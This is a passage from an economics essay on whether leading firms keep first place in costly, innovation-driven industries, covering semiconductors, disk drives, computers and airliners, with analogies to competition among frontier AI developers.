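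A rival that stays in the market after giving up on research can be worse for progress than no rival. Goettler and Gordon simulated two firms as capable as Intel, with no spillovers between them. Once one firm fell seven steps behind, it stopped doing research. The leader then slowed down because nobody threatened it. But the weak firm's products still held prices down, so the leader earned less from each improvement than a monopolist would have. The best chip improved more slowly than it did under a monopoly or when spillovers kept both firms in the race.

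Intel had also faced complaints that it rewarded computer makers for using only its chips, and paid AMD $1.25 billion in 2009 to settle them. Goettler and Gordon therefore simulated shutting AMD out of different shares of the market. Innovation was fastest when AMD could reach only half of all buyers, 4.8 percent faster than with open competition. Buyers did best when AMD could reach 60 percent of them, although the gain was small.

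These figures come from simulations, since nobody has observed the same market without AMD. A difference of 4.2 percent is small enough that different assumptions about buyers could reverse it. The data end in 2004, before the manufacturing delays that later caused Intel to lose its technical lead. The study is still good evidence that a leader can lose its only serious rival without progress slowing much.

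### From a dozen disk-drive makers to three

The disk drive industry consolidated over a longer period. Many firms entered after the mid-1970s, and a shakeout followed. The number of global manufacturers fell from a dozen in 1996 to three in 2016: Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba. Igami and Uetake (2015), in a draft of *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, found that merging had become the main way to leave the industry. Seagate bought Maxtor, which had already absorbed Quantum's drive business. Western Digital bought the drive business that Hitachi had earlier bought from IBM, and Toshiba took over Fujitsu's.

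A merger removes a competitor but can preserve its expertise. The buyer can keep the engineers, factories and patents, and Igami and Uetake found that some mergers made the combined firm more productive. If a failing firm closes instead, its rivals may get none of these benefits.

The published version, *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020), estimated how firms chose between investing, merging and leaving. It found a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, meaning that innovation rises with the first few competitors and then levels off as more are added. The pattern also varied over time and with firms' productivity. On a curve like this, going from twelve firms to six may reduce innovation only a little, while going from three to one may reduce it a lot.

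Igami and Uetake also simulated different merger rules. Blocking mergers preserves competition, but it also stops struggling firms from recovering some of their money by selling out, which gives firms less reason to enter or invest. According to Igami's summary of the paper, the authorities' usual practice of stopping mergers once three or fewer firms remain is about right. Igami and Uetake's 2016 draft had put the best threshold at five or fewer. The estimates therefore give stronger support for keeping several competitors than for any exact number.

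Goettler and Gordon compared the actual processor market with one in which AMD had never existed, and found that Intel would have innovated slightly faster alone. Igami and Uetake's disk-drive study also modelled how firms would enter, merge and leave under different rules, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree about the last few firms. Because the merger rule affects how many firms try to compete in the first place, letting the last competitors merge may not be justified even if the leader would innovate quickly alone.

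### A plateau or a fast near-monopoly

Progress is most likely to level off after trailing firms exit if a new product would earn the leader little more than its old one and nobody else can challenge it. This may be true of large passenger jets, whose makers renew their designs slowly. A near-monopoly should keep improving its products quickly if improvements open up new markets, if customers can easily go without the latest product, or if an outsider with one good idea could still take over.

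The replacement effect is probably weak for AI developers while their market is growing so quickly. In the earlier example, a better product raised the monopolist's profit from $10 billion to $15 billion, so its gain was a third of an outsider's. If the better product earned $100 billion instead, the monopolist would gain $90 billion, nearly as much as the outsider. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year. Not all of that growth is profit, and better models caused only part of it, but a developer growing this fast has little existing income to protect compared with what it might gain. The effect should strengthen as growth slows and old models can satisfy more customers.

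A leading AI developer can slow down more easily than a processor maker can, because customers who pay by the month or per use don't own the model. The leader can keep collecting revenue from an old version without selling an upgrade. Open-weight models partly restore the pressure that Intel faced from its own old chips, because people who have downloaded them can use them indefinitely. If the developers of those models also gave up, the downloaded versions would still limit what the leader could charge for similar quality, but they would stop improving and wouldn't threaten to overtake it.

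An exit could also speed up the leader, because the departing developer's scarce chips and researchers can go to its former rivals. In the table of leaders and followers, the best technology advances 0.6 steps a year when the leader innovates at 0.5 and followers catch up at 0.25. A lone leader could match that if the extra chips and researchers raised its own rate by a fifth. But a leader with no close rival might choose to save the money or slow down for safety instead.

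If two or three companies stopped trying to match the best models but went on selling adequate ones cheaply, progress might be slower than with either several active developers or only one. These companies would reduce the leader's reward for improving without threatening its position, as Goettler and Gordon's weak firm did after it gave up research. Counting the companies that still sell AI models would not reveal the problem, because the number could stay the same while only one of them was still advancing the technology.

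## How often do leading firms in costly industries keep first place?

A firm whose rivals have stopped doing research should keep first place for a long time. But a long lead is weak evidence that a firm's rivals have stopped, because luck alone would keep many leaders in first place for decades.

Suppose the largest firm in an industry has 30 percent of sales and its closest rival has 20 percent. Neither is better at winning customers, and each share drifts up or down at random by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Good and bad years mostly cancel out, so the rival has only about a one-in-five chance of overtaking the leader within 15 years. The chance would reach one half after 50 or 60 years.

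### Leaders in 45 Japanese industries

Statisticians call this kind of drift a random walk. Sutton (2004), in *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, compared it with the record of leading firms in 45 Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer to photocopiers, between 1974 and 1999. He chose Japan partly because mergers were rare there. Only one merger involved leading firms in these industries, so firms that took first place almost always did so by outselling the previous leader.

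Over 15 years, the second-largest firm overtook the leader in 11 of the 45 industries. The random walk predicted 14.7, and any count between 9.4 and 18.9 would have been consistent with it. Sutton repeated the count from other starting dates, and in two of the four cases it fell outside the range that chance would explain.

He also looked at 18 industries in which the top two firms had drawn level at some point. If neither firm had an underlying advantage, the lead should have changed again in about nine of these industries during the second half of the remaining years, but it did so in only five. The published version, *Market Share Dynamics and the "Persistence of Leadership" Debate* (Sutton, 2007), concludes that at least some industries keep their leaders longer than the random walk predicts. The excess is modest, though, and the random walk accounts for most of the persistence in these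 industries.

No firm from outside the leading group took first place in any of the 45 industries. The challengers that succeeded were already established firms, usually in second place.

Fast innovation did not reliably unseat leaders. As cash registers went from electromechanical machines to electronic ones and then to networked computers, one firm after another gained ground. Pocket calculators also improved quickly, but the top two firms both raised their research effort and took customers from everyone else. Margarine makers kept introducing new varieties, but market shares hardly moved because rivals copied anything that sold well. In beer, Asahi rose from fourth place to second with a new dry beer that its rivals were slow to copy. Sutton doubts that an outsider could have predicted these differences from facts about the industries, because they depended partly on what each firm believed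 about its rivals' plans.

*The persistence of market leadership* (Kato and Honjo, 2007) studied Japanese manufacturing from 1975 to 2004 and found that leaders kept their positions for 20 years on average. Leads tended to last longer in industries that need a lot of capital and end sooner in those that do a lot of research. Frontier AI needs a lot of both, so these findings don't show whether its leaders are more likely to keep their positions or lose them.

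Consumer brands show a similar range. Golder, Irwin and Mitra traced the best-selling brands in 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010, according to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary, *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership*. The time it took for half of the leading brands to lose first place ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and the type of product, and very few ever regained it. Leads were shorter in more recent periods.

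### Top firms that became harder to displace

In the United States, however, leading firms have become more likely to keep their positions in recent decades. Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2021), in *Declining Industrial Disruption*, measured how often firms among the top four in their industry by sales were no longer in that group four years later. This rate rose during the 1990s but has fallen since about 2000, from over 20 percent to around 10 percent, according to Bessen's *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition*. If the risk stayed constant, half of the top firms would lose their positions within about 12 years at a rate of 20 percent, and within about 26 years at 10 percent.

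Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the change to software that firms develop for their own use. The top four firms in each industry have increased their spending on it eightfold since 2000, far more than the firms just below them. Walmart, for example, built systems that let its shops stock more products than competitors' shops and respond faster when demand changed. A smaller retailer couldn't buy those systems and would have found them hard to copy.

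Mergers are unlikely to have caused the decline, because leading firms bought other companies less often after the late 1990s (Bessen, 2022, *Why Disruptive Innovation Has Declined Since 2000*). Quartz's *Startups aren't disrupting industries like they used to* reports no significant link between the decline and large firms' research spending. This evidence suggests that leaders gained more protection from systems their rivals couldn't get than from outspending those rivals on research.

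The measure covers industries such as banking, where the displacement rate fell from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s, according to *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023). Few of these industries resemble a research race. The measure also counts a firm that falls from first place to fourth as having kept its position, so it is a better guide to whether firms stay in the leading group than to whether they keep first place. The decline may also be largely American. *Some facts on business dynamism among market leaders*, an OECD working paper on 15 European countries between 2000 and 2019, found that challengers threatened leading firms about as much at the end of the period as at the start, with only some signs of decline.

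Bessen and Wang (2024) come closer to measuring discouragement. Using US Census data on individual firms, they found that firms invest significantly less in software, research and other assets related to innovation when their rivals invest more. They suggest that one firm's investment can reduce the return on its rivals' investments by making them obsolete. A few hundred companies account for most of the growth in this spending, while many others, including large ones, regularly invest little.

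### Cars, tyres and televisions

Industry averages can hide what happens when a technology is new. Steven Klepper reconstructed the early years of a few American industries, firm by firm. The table uses figures from *The Evolution of Geographic Structure in New Industries* (Klepper, 2006).

| US industry | Firms that entered | Most producers at once | Producers later | Leaders' share of the market |
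|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 725 by 1966 | 272 in 1909 | 9 in 1941 | Three firms had over 80% in the 1930s |
| Tyres | 533 by 1930 | 278 in 1922 | 24 in 1970 | Four firms had over 70% from 1933 |
| Televisions | 177 by 1989 | 105 in 1949 | About 30 in the late 1960s | Four firms had 61% of black-and-white sales and 65.5% of colour in the late 1960s |

Most car makers left the industry while their market was booming. Output grew by more than 20 percent a year on average in the 15 years after the number of producers peaked. Rapid growth in sales of AI models may therefore not prevent a shakeout.

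Klepper explains these shakeouts by the advantage larger firms have in research, since they can apply each improvement to more output. If an improvement costs $1 million to develop and saves $10 a car, it pays for a firm that makes 200,000 cars but not for one that makes 50,000. Firms that enter early have more time to grow, so they can afford more improvements, which help them grow further. Eventually new entrants have no prospect of catching up, and entry stops. *Firm Survival and the Evolution of Oligopoly* (Klepper, 2002) tests how early entry and prior experience affected survival in these three industries and in penicillin, which had a similar shakeout.

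Experience in a related industry mattered most in television manufacturing, where no new company succeeded in the long run. About a third of the firms that entered had made radios, and they accounted for 13 of the 14 largest television makers in the industry's history. Four of the top five had been among the five largest radio makers in 1940.

In the car industry, experience with carriages, bicycles or engines helped firms survive, but carmaking was different enough from that work to leave room for newcomers. Many of the best newcomers were spinoffs, which Klepper defines as firms started by former employees of an existing producer. Spinoffs were about a fifth of the entrants, but they produced 11 of the 15 leading makes in 1916. Most of the successful founders had worked for one of the leading firms. Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, is also a spinoff by this definition.

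Economists disagree about why so many tyre makers failed. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (1994) attributes the shakeout to a single invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916, which made large-scale production much cheaper. Firms that didn't adopt the new technology left the industry. If that account is right, a shakeout can depend more on who adopts one invention than on who started first. In Klepper's account, an early lead grows through many small improvements, so a latecomer can't catch up with one purchase.

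The surviving American television makers then lost to Japanese companies, which had not been part of the American shakeout. These companies had learned to use semiconductors in radios and stayed ahead in using them in televisions. By 1989 only three American producers were left, and none lasted much longer. RCA had been one of the first two firms to start production, in 1946, and was still one of the two largest American makers more than 20 years later, but its position did not protect it from Japanese firms with better technology.

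A generation of firms can stay on top even when its individual members don't. Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) found in *Superstar Firms through the Generations* that most of the largest American manufacturers in the 1910s, the 1950s and the 2010s dated from around 1900, though the companies at the top changed substantially over the century. In their model, the generation's advantage came from a new technology that worked well at large scale and from what firms learned by using it early. In Britain, by contrast, new groups of young industrial companies replaced the leading young companies of 1919, first by 1948 and again by 2018, according to SUFE's *A Special Generation of US Companies Remains on Top*.

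### IBM keeps the mainframe and loses computing

Remington Rand sold computers commercially in the United States before IBM did, delivering its first UNIVAC in 1951, but IBM overtook it within a few years. Like the radio makers that moved into televisions, IBM already had the right customers, because thousands of businesses rented its punched-card machines.

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of mainframes, the large central computers that companies and governments used to keep their records. Customers could start with a small model and move to a larger one without rewriting their programs. T. A. Wise put the cost at $5 billion over four years in a 1966 *Fortune* article. IBM's revenue in 1964 was only about $3.2 billion. IBM spent much of the money on factories and on computers it rented out, so it paid for each machine long before the rent covered the cost.

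Rivals faced the same problem with far fewer customers. IBM had roughly 70 percent of the market, and seven American companies shared most of the rest. One of them, General Electric, sold most of its computer business to Honeywell in 1970. RCA had built machines that resembled the System/360 and charged less for them, but it left the computer business in 1971 and wrote off $490 million. Sperry Rand, which by then owned UNIVAC, took over many of RCA's customers.

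General Electric left the computer business even though its total sales in 1970 were larger than IBM's. It was also developing nuclear reactors and jet engines, which needed large investments, and it judged that its money would be better spent on them. A profitable older business can help a trailing firm stay in a race, but it also gives managers other uses for the money.

Newcomers could still enter the mainframe market after the exits. Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's chief designers, left IBM in 1970 and started a company to make computers that could run IBM's software, so customers could switch from IBM without replacing their programs. Fujitsu, a Japanese computer maker, provided much of the money, and the company delivered its first machine in 1975. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible mainframes, with help from the Japanese government, which wanted a domestic computer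 industry.

IBM outlasted these challengers too. Amdahl and Hitachi stopped making compatible mainframes around 2000, leaving IBM almost alone in selling machines that run its mainframe software. IBM introduced its latest generation, the z17, in 2025, and has led this market for about 70 years.

But most computing moved to smaller machines. Digital Equipment Corporation started in 1957 with $70,000 of venture capital, and in 1965 it began selling a small computer, the PDP-8, for $18,000. Its customers were laboratories and factories that had never been able to afford a computer. It didn't need $5 billion because it wasn't trying to replace a bank's mainframe. By the 1980s it was one of the largest computer companies in the world, and personal computers were starting to draw computing away from its machines, as its machines had drawn computing away from mainframes.

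IBM entered the personal computer business in 1981 and at first sold more than anyone else. It bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which were both free to sell them to IBM's competitors. Cheaper copies of its computers soon took most of the market. IBM lost about $5 billion in 1992 and $8 billion in 1993, and in 2005 it sold its personal computer business to Lenovo, a Chinese company.

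Government also weakened IBM's hold on computing. The United States brought an antitrust case against the company in 1969 and dropped it in 1982. Antitrust pressure led IBM to sell software separately from its computers, a decision Bessen credits with creating the modern software industry. It is therefore hard to know how much of computing IBM would have kept without this pressure.

### Two wide-body jets in a market for one

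Boeing led the market for passenger jets from around 1960, but it too had started behind. Britain's de Havilland put the first jet airliner, the Comet, into service in 1952. A series of crashes grounded the Comet, and Boeing's 707 followed in 1958.

The clearest case of two trailing firms failing to share a market successfully came in the 1970s. American airlines wanted a wide-body jet smaller than Boeing's 747, and Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each designed one with three engines. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 entered service in 1971 and Lockheed's TriStar in 1972. The two aircraft were so alike that airlines split their orders between them.

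By a common estimate, Lockheed needed to sell about 500 TriStars to recover its costs, but it built only 250. McDonnell Douglas built 386 DC-10s for airlines. One firm might have made a profit on the combined 636 aircraft, but neither would leave the market to the other, and their war of attrition lasted about ten years.

Public money helped Lockheed stay in the airliner business. Rolls-Royce, which made the TriStar's engines, went bankrupt in 1971. The British government rescued it, and the US Congress then guaranteed $250 million of loans to Lockheed. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion on the TriStar. In 1981 it announced that it would stop making the plane, and it went back to relying on military work.

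McDonnell Douglas won the contest but gained little. It had spent ten years selling at low prices and never developed a full range of new airliners. Its last wide-body, the MD-11, was a stretched and modernised DC-10. When it merged with Boeing in 1997, McDonnell Douglas had only 6 percent of the world's undelivered orders for large passenger jets, compared with 64 percent for Boeing and 30 percent for Airbus, according to the European Commission. The merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from about 5,000 to 5,800, and Boeing soon stopped making most of McDonnell Douglas's airliners.

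### The latecomers with state money

Airbus entered the airliner market while Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas were competing with each other. French and German companies founded it in 1970, and Spanish and British companies later joined. Governments lent them much of the money to develop each aircraft. The companies repaid the loans from sales, so the governments bore much of the loss if an aircraft sold badly.

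Such loans make discouragement much weaker, because Airbus's owners had far less to lose than a private firm facing the same odds. Airbus also began with a product its rivals didn't offer, a twin-engine wide-body jet, which was cheaper to run than one with three engines.

Even so, catching up took decades. Airbus's first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974 and sold slowly at first. Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003. Boeing regained first place in 2012 and held it through 2018. It lost the lead after two crashes of its new 737 MAX killed 346 people and regulators grounded the model, and Airbus has delivered more aircraft every year since.

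The World Trade Organization found that both Airbus and Boeing had received unlawful subsidies, Boeing's largely through tax breaks and government research contracts. State money explains how Airbus survived long enough to have a chance of overtaking Boeing, but since both firms received it, it doesn't by itself explain why Airbus succeeded.

Boeing has lost first place, and with it the power to decide when the industry moves to a new generation of aircraft. It has still kept half of a market with only two large suppliers, because airlines that already fly its aircraft have trained pilots and stocked spare parts for them, and because Airbus can't build enough aircraft to serve everyone.

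Bombardier, a Canadian company, was one of two later entrants that also relied on governments. It developed a smaller jet, the CSeries, and ran short of money. Quebec invested $1 billion in the project in 2015, but Airbus, the market leader, took control of it in 2018 without paying any cash and added the jet to its own range as the A220.

COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company founded in 2008, put its C919 into airline service in 2023. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2020 that COMAC had received between $49 billion and $72 billion in state-related support. Despite this support, the C919 still depends on engines from a joint venture between an American and a French company, and the United States suspended their export for several weeks in 2025. The head of Europe's aviation regulator said that year that the aircraft would need another three to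 six years to win European approval.

### Old designs with new engines

Boeing's 737 entered service in 1968 and the Airbus A320 in 1988. Both companies have updated their aircraft several times, most recently with new engines in 2016 and 2017, and the 737 and A320 remain the world's two best-selling passenger jets.

Neither company is rushing to replace them. Airbus said in March 2025 that it aimed to put a successor to the A320 into service in the second half of the 2030s. Boeing's then chief executive said in 2022 that the company wouldn't introduce a new aircraft before the mid-2030s, although the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Boeing had begun early work on a replacement for the 737. If both successors arrive in 2037, the 737 will have been in service for 69 years and the A320 for 49.

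This looks like the plateau that theory predicts when a new product would mostly replace sales of an old one. Events in 2010 and 2011 support that reading. Airbus offered new engines on the A320 after Bombardier had announced the CSeries. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but offered new engines on the 737 instead when American Airlines was about to place a huge order with Airbus. Competition made both companies move faster, but each did only what it needed to match the other.

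Still, the aircraft have improved more than their age suggests. Kharina and Rutherford of the International Council on Clean Transportation calculated in 2015 that the average fuel burn of new passenger jets had fallen by about 45 percent between 1968 and 2014, or 1.3 percent a year. Much of the gain came from engine makers, which compete for places on the same aircraft. Manufacturers also have good reasons to wait before replacing a design, because a new airliner costs many billions of dollars, takes years to certify, and may not save much fuel until better engines are ready. The long life of these two designs is evidence of a plateau, but a third strong manufacturer might not have ended it much sooner.

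### Industries famous for their survivors

IBM and Boeing are easy to think of because they lasted. Anyone who picks examples this way will overestimate how long leaders survive, since companies that lost early left fewer traces. Gerard Tellis and Peter Golder, in an article for the website MarketingProfs, argue that the same bias exaggerates the rewards of being first to market. Surveys of existing companies miss the pioneers that failed, and successful latecomers sometimes describe themselves as pioneers. Gillette, for example, entered the safety razor market decades after it began.

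Klepper's industries have a similar problem. His workshop slides, *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, describe cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin as extreme cases of shakeouts and lasers as the exception. The number of American laser makers kept growing for more than 30 years. Surgeons, factories and telephone companies needed different kinds of laser, so a firm that led in one kind had little advantage in the others. AI developers would be more like car makers if one general model could do most jobs well, and more like laser makers if customers came to prefer specialised models.

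Sutton's 45 industries are a better guide to the typical case, because he included every industry he could find adequate data for. But he warned that a different set of industries could change even his result. Requiring a continuous record of more than 20 years also favours products that were already established, such as sugar, pencils and refrigerators. Their leaders had probably survived the most dangerous years before his data begin.

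In young industries, the first leader often loses its place. Olds was the first great American car maker, selling more than 5,000 cars by 1904, but by 1911 Ford and General Motors were the top two. UNIVAC lost its lead to IBM within about five years, and the Comet lost its place to the 707 within about six. RCA's long lead in televisions is an exception, but the leading radio makers already knew most of what they needed to make televisions. If the market for general AI models began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it was only about four years old in December 2026. A base rate from mature industries would therefore overstate how safe its leaders are.

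High costs don't guarantee a long lead even in a mature industry. Chipmaking needs factories that cost tens of billions of dollars, and its technical leader has changed within the past decade.

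## Why has the lead in chipmaking changed hands?

Chipmakers move to a new generation of technology every few years, and each generation costs more than the last. A leading factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and now costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics. Even so, the lead has changed hands in memory chips, which store data, in logic chips, which process it, and in the lithography machines that print circuits on both.

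ICLE argues that each generation is a new race in which past success gives little advantage. If so, falling behind would not discourage rivals much. The history of memory chips fits this view for about 20 years, then contradicts it for the next 30.

### A new leader every generation

In 1970, Intel introduced the first commercially successful chip for DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. An efficient chip factory cost only $4 million in 1971 (Lee, 2015, *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle*), so start-ups could enter, as Intel had. By the end of the decade, Intel had about a dozen competitors. In a passage reprinted on the business website Commoncog, Andrew Grove, who later ran Intel, remembered an analyst who reported on each generation of memory chips as if it were a round of boxing, with one round going to Intel, the next to Mostek and the next to Texas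 Instruments.

Japanese electronics companies then took over the DRAM market, partly because they kept building factories during downturns when American firms cut back. Intel's share fell from over 80 percent in the 1970s to 2 or 3 percent by 1984, according to Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace*. In 1985 Intel decided to leave the DRAM business. Rumelt notes that its microprocessors were already profitable and growing, which made the choice easier because Intel had a better use for its engineers and factories. It went on to lead in microprocessors for decades.

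The lead kept passing from one Japanese company to another. A former head of Samsung's memory division, quoted by Lee, recalled that NEC led in 256-kilobit chips, Toshiba in 1-megabit chips and Hitachi in 4-megabit chips.

### One leader for thirty years

Samsung began making DRAM in 1983 and took the lead in 1992. Lee attributes this mainly to its early move to 8-inch wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers print chips. An 8-inch wafer has 78 percent more area than a 6-inch one, so it yields many more chips. Prices fell so quickly that manufacturers who cut their costs late could not survive. A 4-megabit chip sold for about $40 when the leaders began mass production and for about $2 within four years.

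After that, Samsung stayed in first place until 2025. A chip generation lasts three or four years, according to *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015), so Samsung led for about nine generations. If three firms had started each generation with equal chances, the winner of the first would have had about a one in 6,600 chance of also winning the next eight, so some of Samsung's advantage must have carried over from one generation to the next.

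Lee argues that Samsung's success funded further success. From 1993 to 2000, its DRAM division invested 4.7 times as much a year as the four largest Japanese makers did on average. Its profits let it keep spending in downturns, when rivals were cutting back, so it adopted new processes early. A new process produces many faulty chips until engineers learn how to run it, and a firm that starts early learns this before its rivals. Shin likewise thinks that skill at mass production explains Samsung's long lead better than skill at developing new chips.

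The early instability ICLE describes happened when entry was cheap. By 2004, an efficient factory cost $3 billion, and no new firm entered the DRAM business between 2000 and 2014.

### A war of attrition in DRAM

Samsung's rivals did not leave the DRAM market quickly after falling behind. A shortage in 2006 made DRAM very profitable, and manufacturers borrowed heavily to expand. They kept expanding in 2007 even as losses mounted, because a firm that skipped the newest process would have had higher costs than its rivals in the next downturn. By 2008, prices had fallen below the cost of materials, and the industry lost $8 billion in the first three quarters of the year.

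Qimonda, a German company that Infineon had spun off in 2006, failed first. McKinsey's *Memory* credits it with leading the industry's move to 12-inch wafers, while Lee credits Samsung. Qimonda stored data in trenches cut into the silicon, while most of its rivals stacked the storage on top. TrendForce's *Major events in the 2008 DRAM industry* (2009) put the trench design's market share at 8 percent by 2008, when Qimonda announced a replacement. IEEE Spectrum reported that the German state of Saxony offered a loan of €150 million, and that Infineon and a Portuguese bank together offered another €175 million. Qimonda still filed for insolvency in January 2009.

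Elpida, which combined the DRAM businesses of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, lasted three years longer, with help from the Japanese government. Samsung remained profitable from 2010 to 2012 while its rivals lost money, partly because it sold more specialised chips for phones and servers. In late 2011 it held a record 45 percent of the market and had the industry's largest capital budget, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Posts Record 45% Share of DRAM Market*. Elpida went bankrupt in February 2012, and the American company Micron bought it the following year. Some 20 companies had made DRAM in the mid-1990s, but after the sale Samsung, Micron and SK hynix were the only large ones left.

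Companies that had other businesses generally left the DRAM market sooner and lost less. Texas Instruments sold its DRAM business to Micron in 1998, and Toshiba sold Micron a DRAM factory in 2001. Qimonda and Elpida made little besides memory, so they had almost nothing to fall back on if they left.

### The runner-up that banks kept alive

SK hynix, then called Hynix, nearly failed too. It ran out of money in the 2001 downturn, and Korean banks rescued it. The United States and the European Union concluded that the Korean government was behind the rescue and put extra duties on Hynix's chips in 2003. A blog post by the design-software company Cadence later described Hynix as permanently beholden to its bankers, who seemed willing to keep funding it in the hope that its competitors would give up first.

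In the first quarter of 2025, SK hynix passed Samsung in DRAM revenue for the first time, with 36 percent of the market to Samsung's 34 percent. It did so because of its sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of DRAM chips placed beside an AI processor so that data can move quickly between the two. SK hynix had 70 percent of HBM sales, according to Counterpoint Research's *SK Hynix Takes Top Spot For First Time on Continued HBM Demand* (2025). *HBM helps SK Hynix claim crown as Samsung loses DRAM leadership*, by Fan and Chen, also attributes the change mainly to HBM.

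Samsung had retaken first place in DRAM from SK hynix by the second quarter of 2026, and in the third it had 38 percent of revenue, compared with 29 percent for SK hynix and 21 percent for Micron, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). A Counterpoint analyst quoted by 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*, expects Samsung to take the lead in HBM from SK hynix as well in 2027, because customers have responded well to its version of HBM4, the next generation.

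### A state-backed newcomer

The fourth-largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), started only in 2016, in the Chinese city of Hefei, with government funding. Its early designs drew on technology from the bankrupt Qimonda. Its share of DRAM revenue rose from 5 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 9 percent a year later. After years of losses, it made a quarterly profit of 54.4 billion yuan, about $8 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026).

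It is too early to conclude that CXMT can survive without state support, because almost every DRAM maker was earning a lot of money in 2026. Demand from AI data centres had raised prices so much that total DRAM revenue was more than four times its level a year earlier, and SK hynix had an operating margin of almost 80 percent. Taiwan's Nanya, which makes older kinds of DRAM that the big three are abandoning, increased its revenue by 60 percent in a single quarter (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). CXMT still trails in HBM and in the share of its chips that work. Its market share fell from 10 to 9 percent in the third quarter, and Counterpoint expects it to fall further as HBM4 sales grow.

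### From 25 makers of advanced logic chips to three

The number of companies able to make the most advanced logic chips fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16, according to Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2021). They think the likely cause is that the fixed costs of each new generation grew by 13 percent a year while the chip market grew by 5 percent.

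Rising costs probably explain only part of the fall. Under the free-entry formula, those growth rates would have reduced the number of firms from 25 to about 15. Companies also had an unusually attractive way to leave manufacturing. They could give up their factories, keep designing chips and pay a foundry (a contract manufacturer) to make them. AMD did this in 2009, when it separated from its factories, which became GlobalFoundries, owned mainly by Abu Dhabi's state investment company, Mubadala.

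In August 2018, GlobalFoundries put its next generation of chipmaking, called 7 nanometres, on hold indefinitely (GlobalFoundries, 2018). These names are labels rather than measurements, and Intel's 10-nanometre process was roughly equivalent to other companies' 7. The company's technology chief said that the process itself had no technical problems (Shilov and Cutress, 2018, *GlobalFoundries Stops All 7nm Development*). But GlobalFoundries had only one advanced factory to spread its research costs over, and competing would have cost another $10 billion to $15 billion. Its owner, Mubadala, had already spent more than $20 billion in ten years without making a profit.

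GlobalFoundries also couldn't make just one more generation of chips. Customers choose a foundry partly for the generations that will follow, so offering 7 nanometres would have meant committing to 5 and 3 too. Staying in a race can therefore cost much more than the next round. GlobalFoundries' most important customer, AMD, had already designed its first 7-nanometre product for Taiwan's TSMC.

### How Intel fell behind TSMC

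After GlobalFoundries left the race, only Intel, Samsung and TSMC remained. Intel had led for decades, but it had just delayed its 10-nanometre chips until 2019, five years after its previous generation. TSMC passed Intel when it began offering 7-nanometre chips in 2018. AMD was about to have a more advanced process than Intel for the first time this century, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development*.

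Intel was still trying to improve, but it had tried to pack in far more transistors in one step than usual, and too many of the chips came out faulty. A shortage of research money doesn't seem to have been the problem. Even in 2024, Intel spent $16.5 billion on research and development, compared with TSMC's $6.4 billion, although Intel's figure includes the cost of designing its own chips. A leader can evidently lose its place by taking a technical risk that fails, even while outspending its rivals.

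TSMC, founded in 1987 with money from the Taiwanese government and the Dutch company Philips, makes only chips that other companies design. It could therefore win orders from companies that didn't want to pay a competitor, and the growth of smartphones brought it very large orders. Each year since 2009 it has spent around 30 to 50 percent of its revenue on factories and equipment. ICLE attributes TSMC's lead partly to its early investment in a new kind of lithography. That investment helped later, but TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with the older kind.

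By 2025, TSMC had 69.9 percent of the world's foundry revenue, according to Tom's Hardware. Samsung started making 2-nanometre chips, the newest generation, that year. Intel is using its 18A process to try to catch up, and in November 2026 it announced the first outside customer for the process (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). Intel's chief executive said about 70 percent of 18A chips worked. But Intel didn't name the customer or say how much it would buy, and the deal may only formalise a reported 2025 agreement with Microsoft (ABC Money, 2026, *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips*).

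Thompson and Spanuth calculated that, if costs and the market kept growing at the same rates, the market would have room for only one maker of advanced chips by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They meant this as a sign that the trend couldn't continue, and at the end of 2026 there were still three. AI had made the market much larger than they could have assumed, and the US government had taken a 10 percent stake in Intel in 2025.

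### Japan tries to return

Japanese companies gave up making the most advanced logic chips more than a decade ago. In 2022 the government backed a new company, Rapidus, to start again at 2 nanometres, and it has received $15 billion in state support. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes Rapidus as the first new leading-edge chipmaker in decades. James found that in July 2026 the company had a working prototype transistor and some 60 potential customers, but no committed buyer of large volumes.

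Rapidus has since missed a summer deadline to show that it could make working memory cells, which every processor needs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. In December, the company postponed mass production of some chips to the year ending in March 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Rapidus delays mass production of some advanced chips until 2029*. It attributed the delay to customers' more demanding requirements, and still plans to make other chips in the year ending in March 2028.

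### One supplier of the most advanced lithography machines

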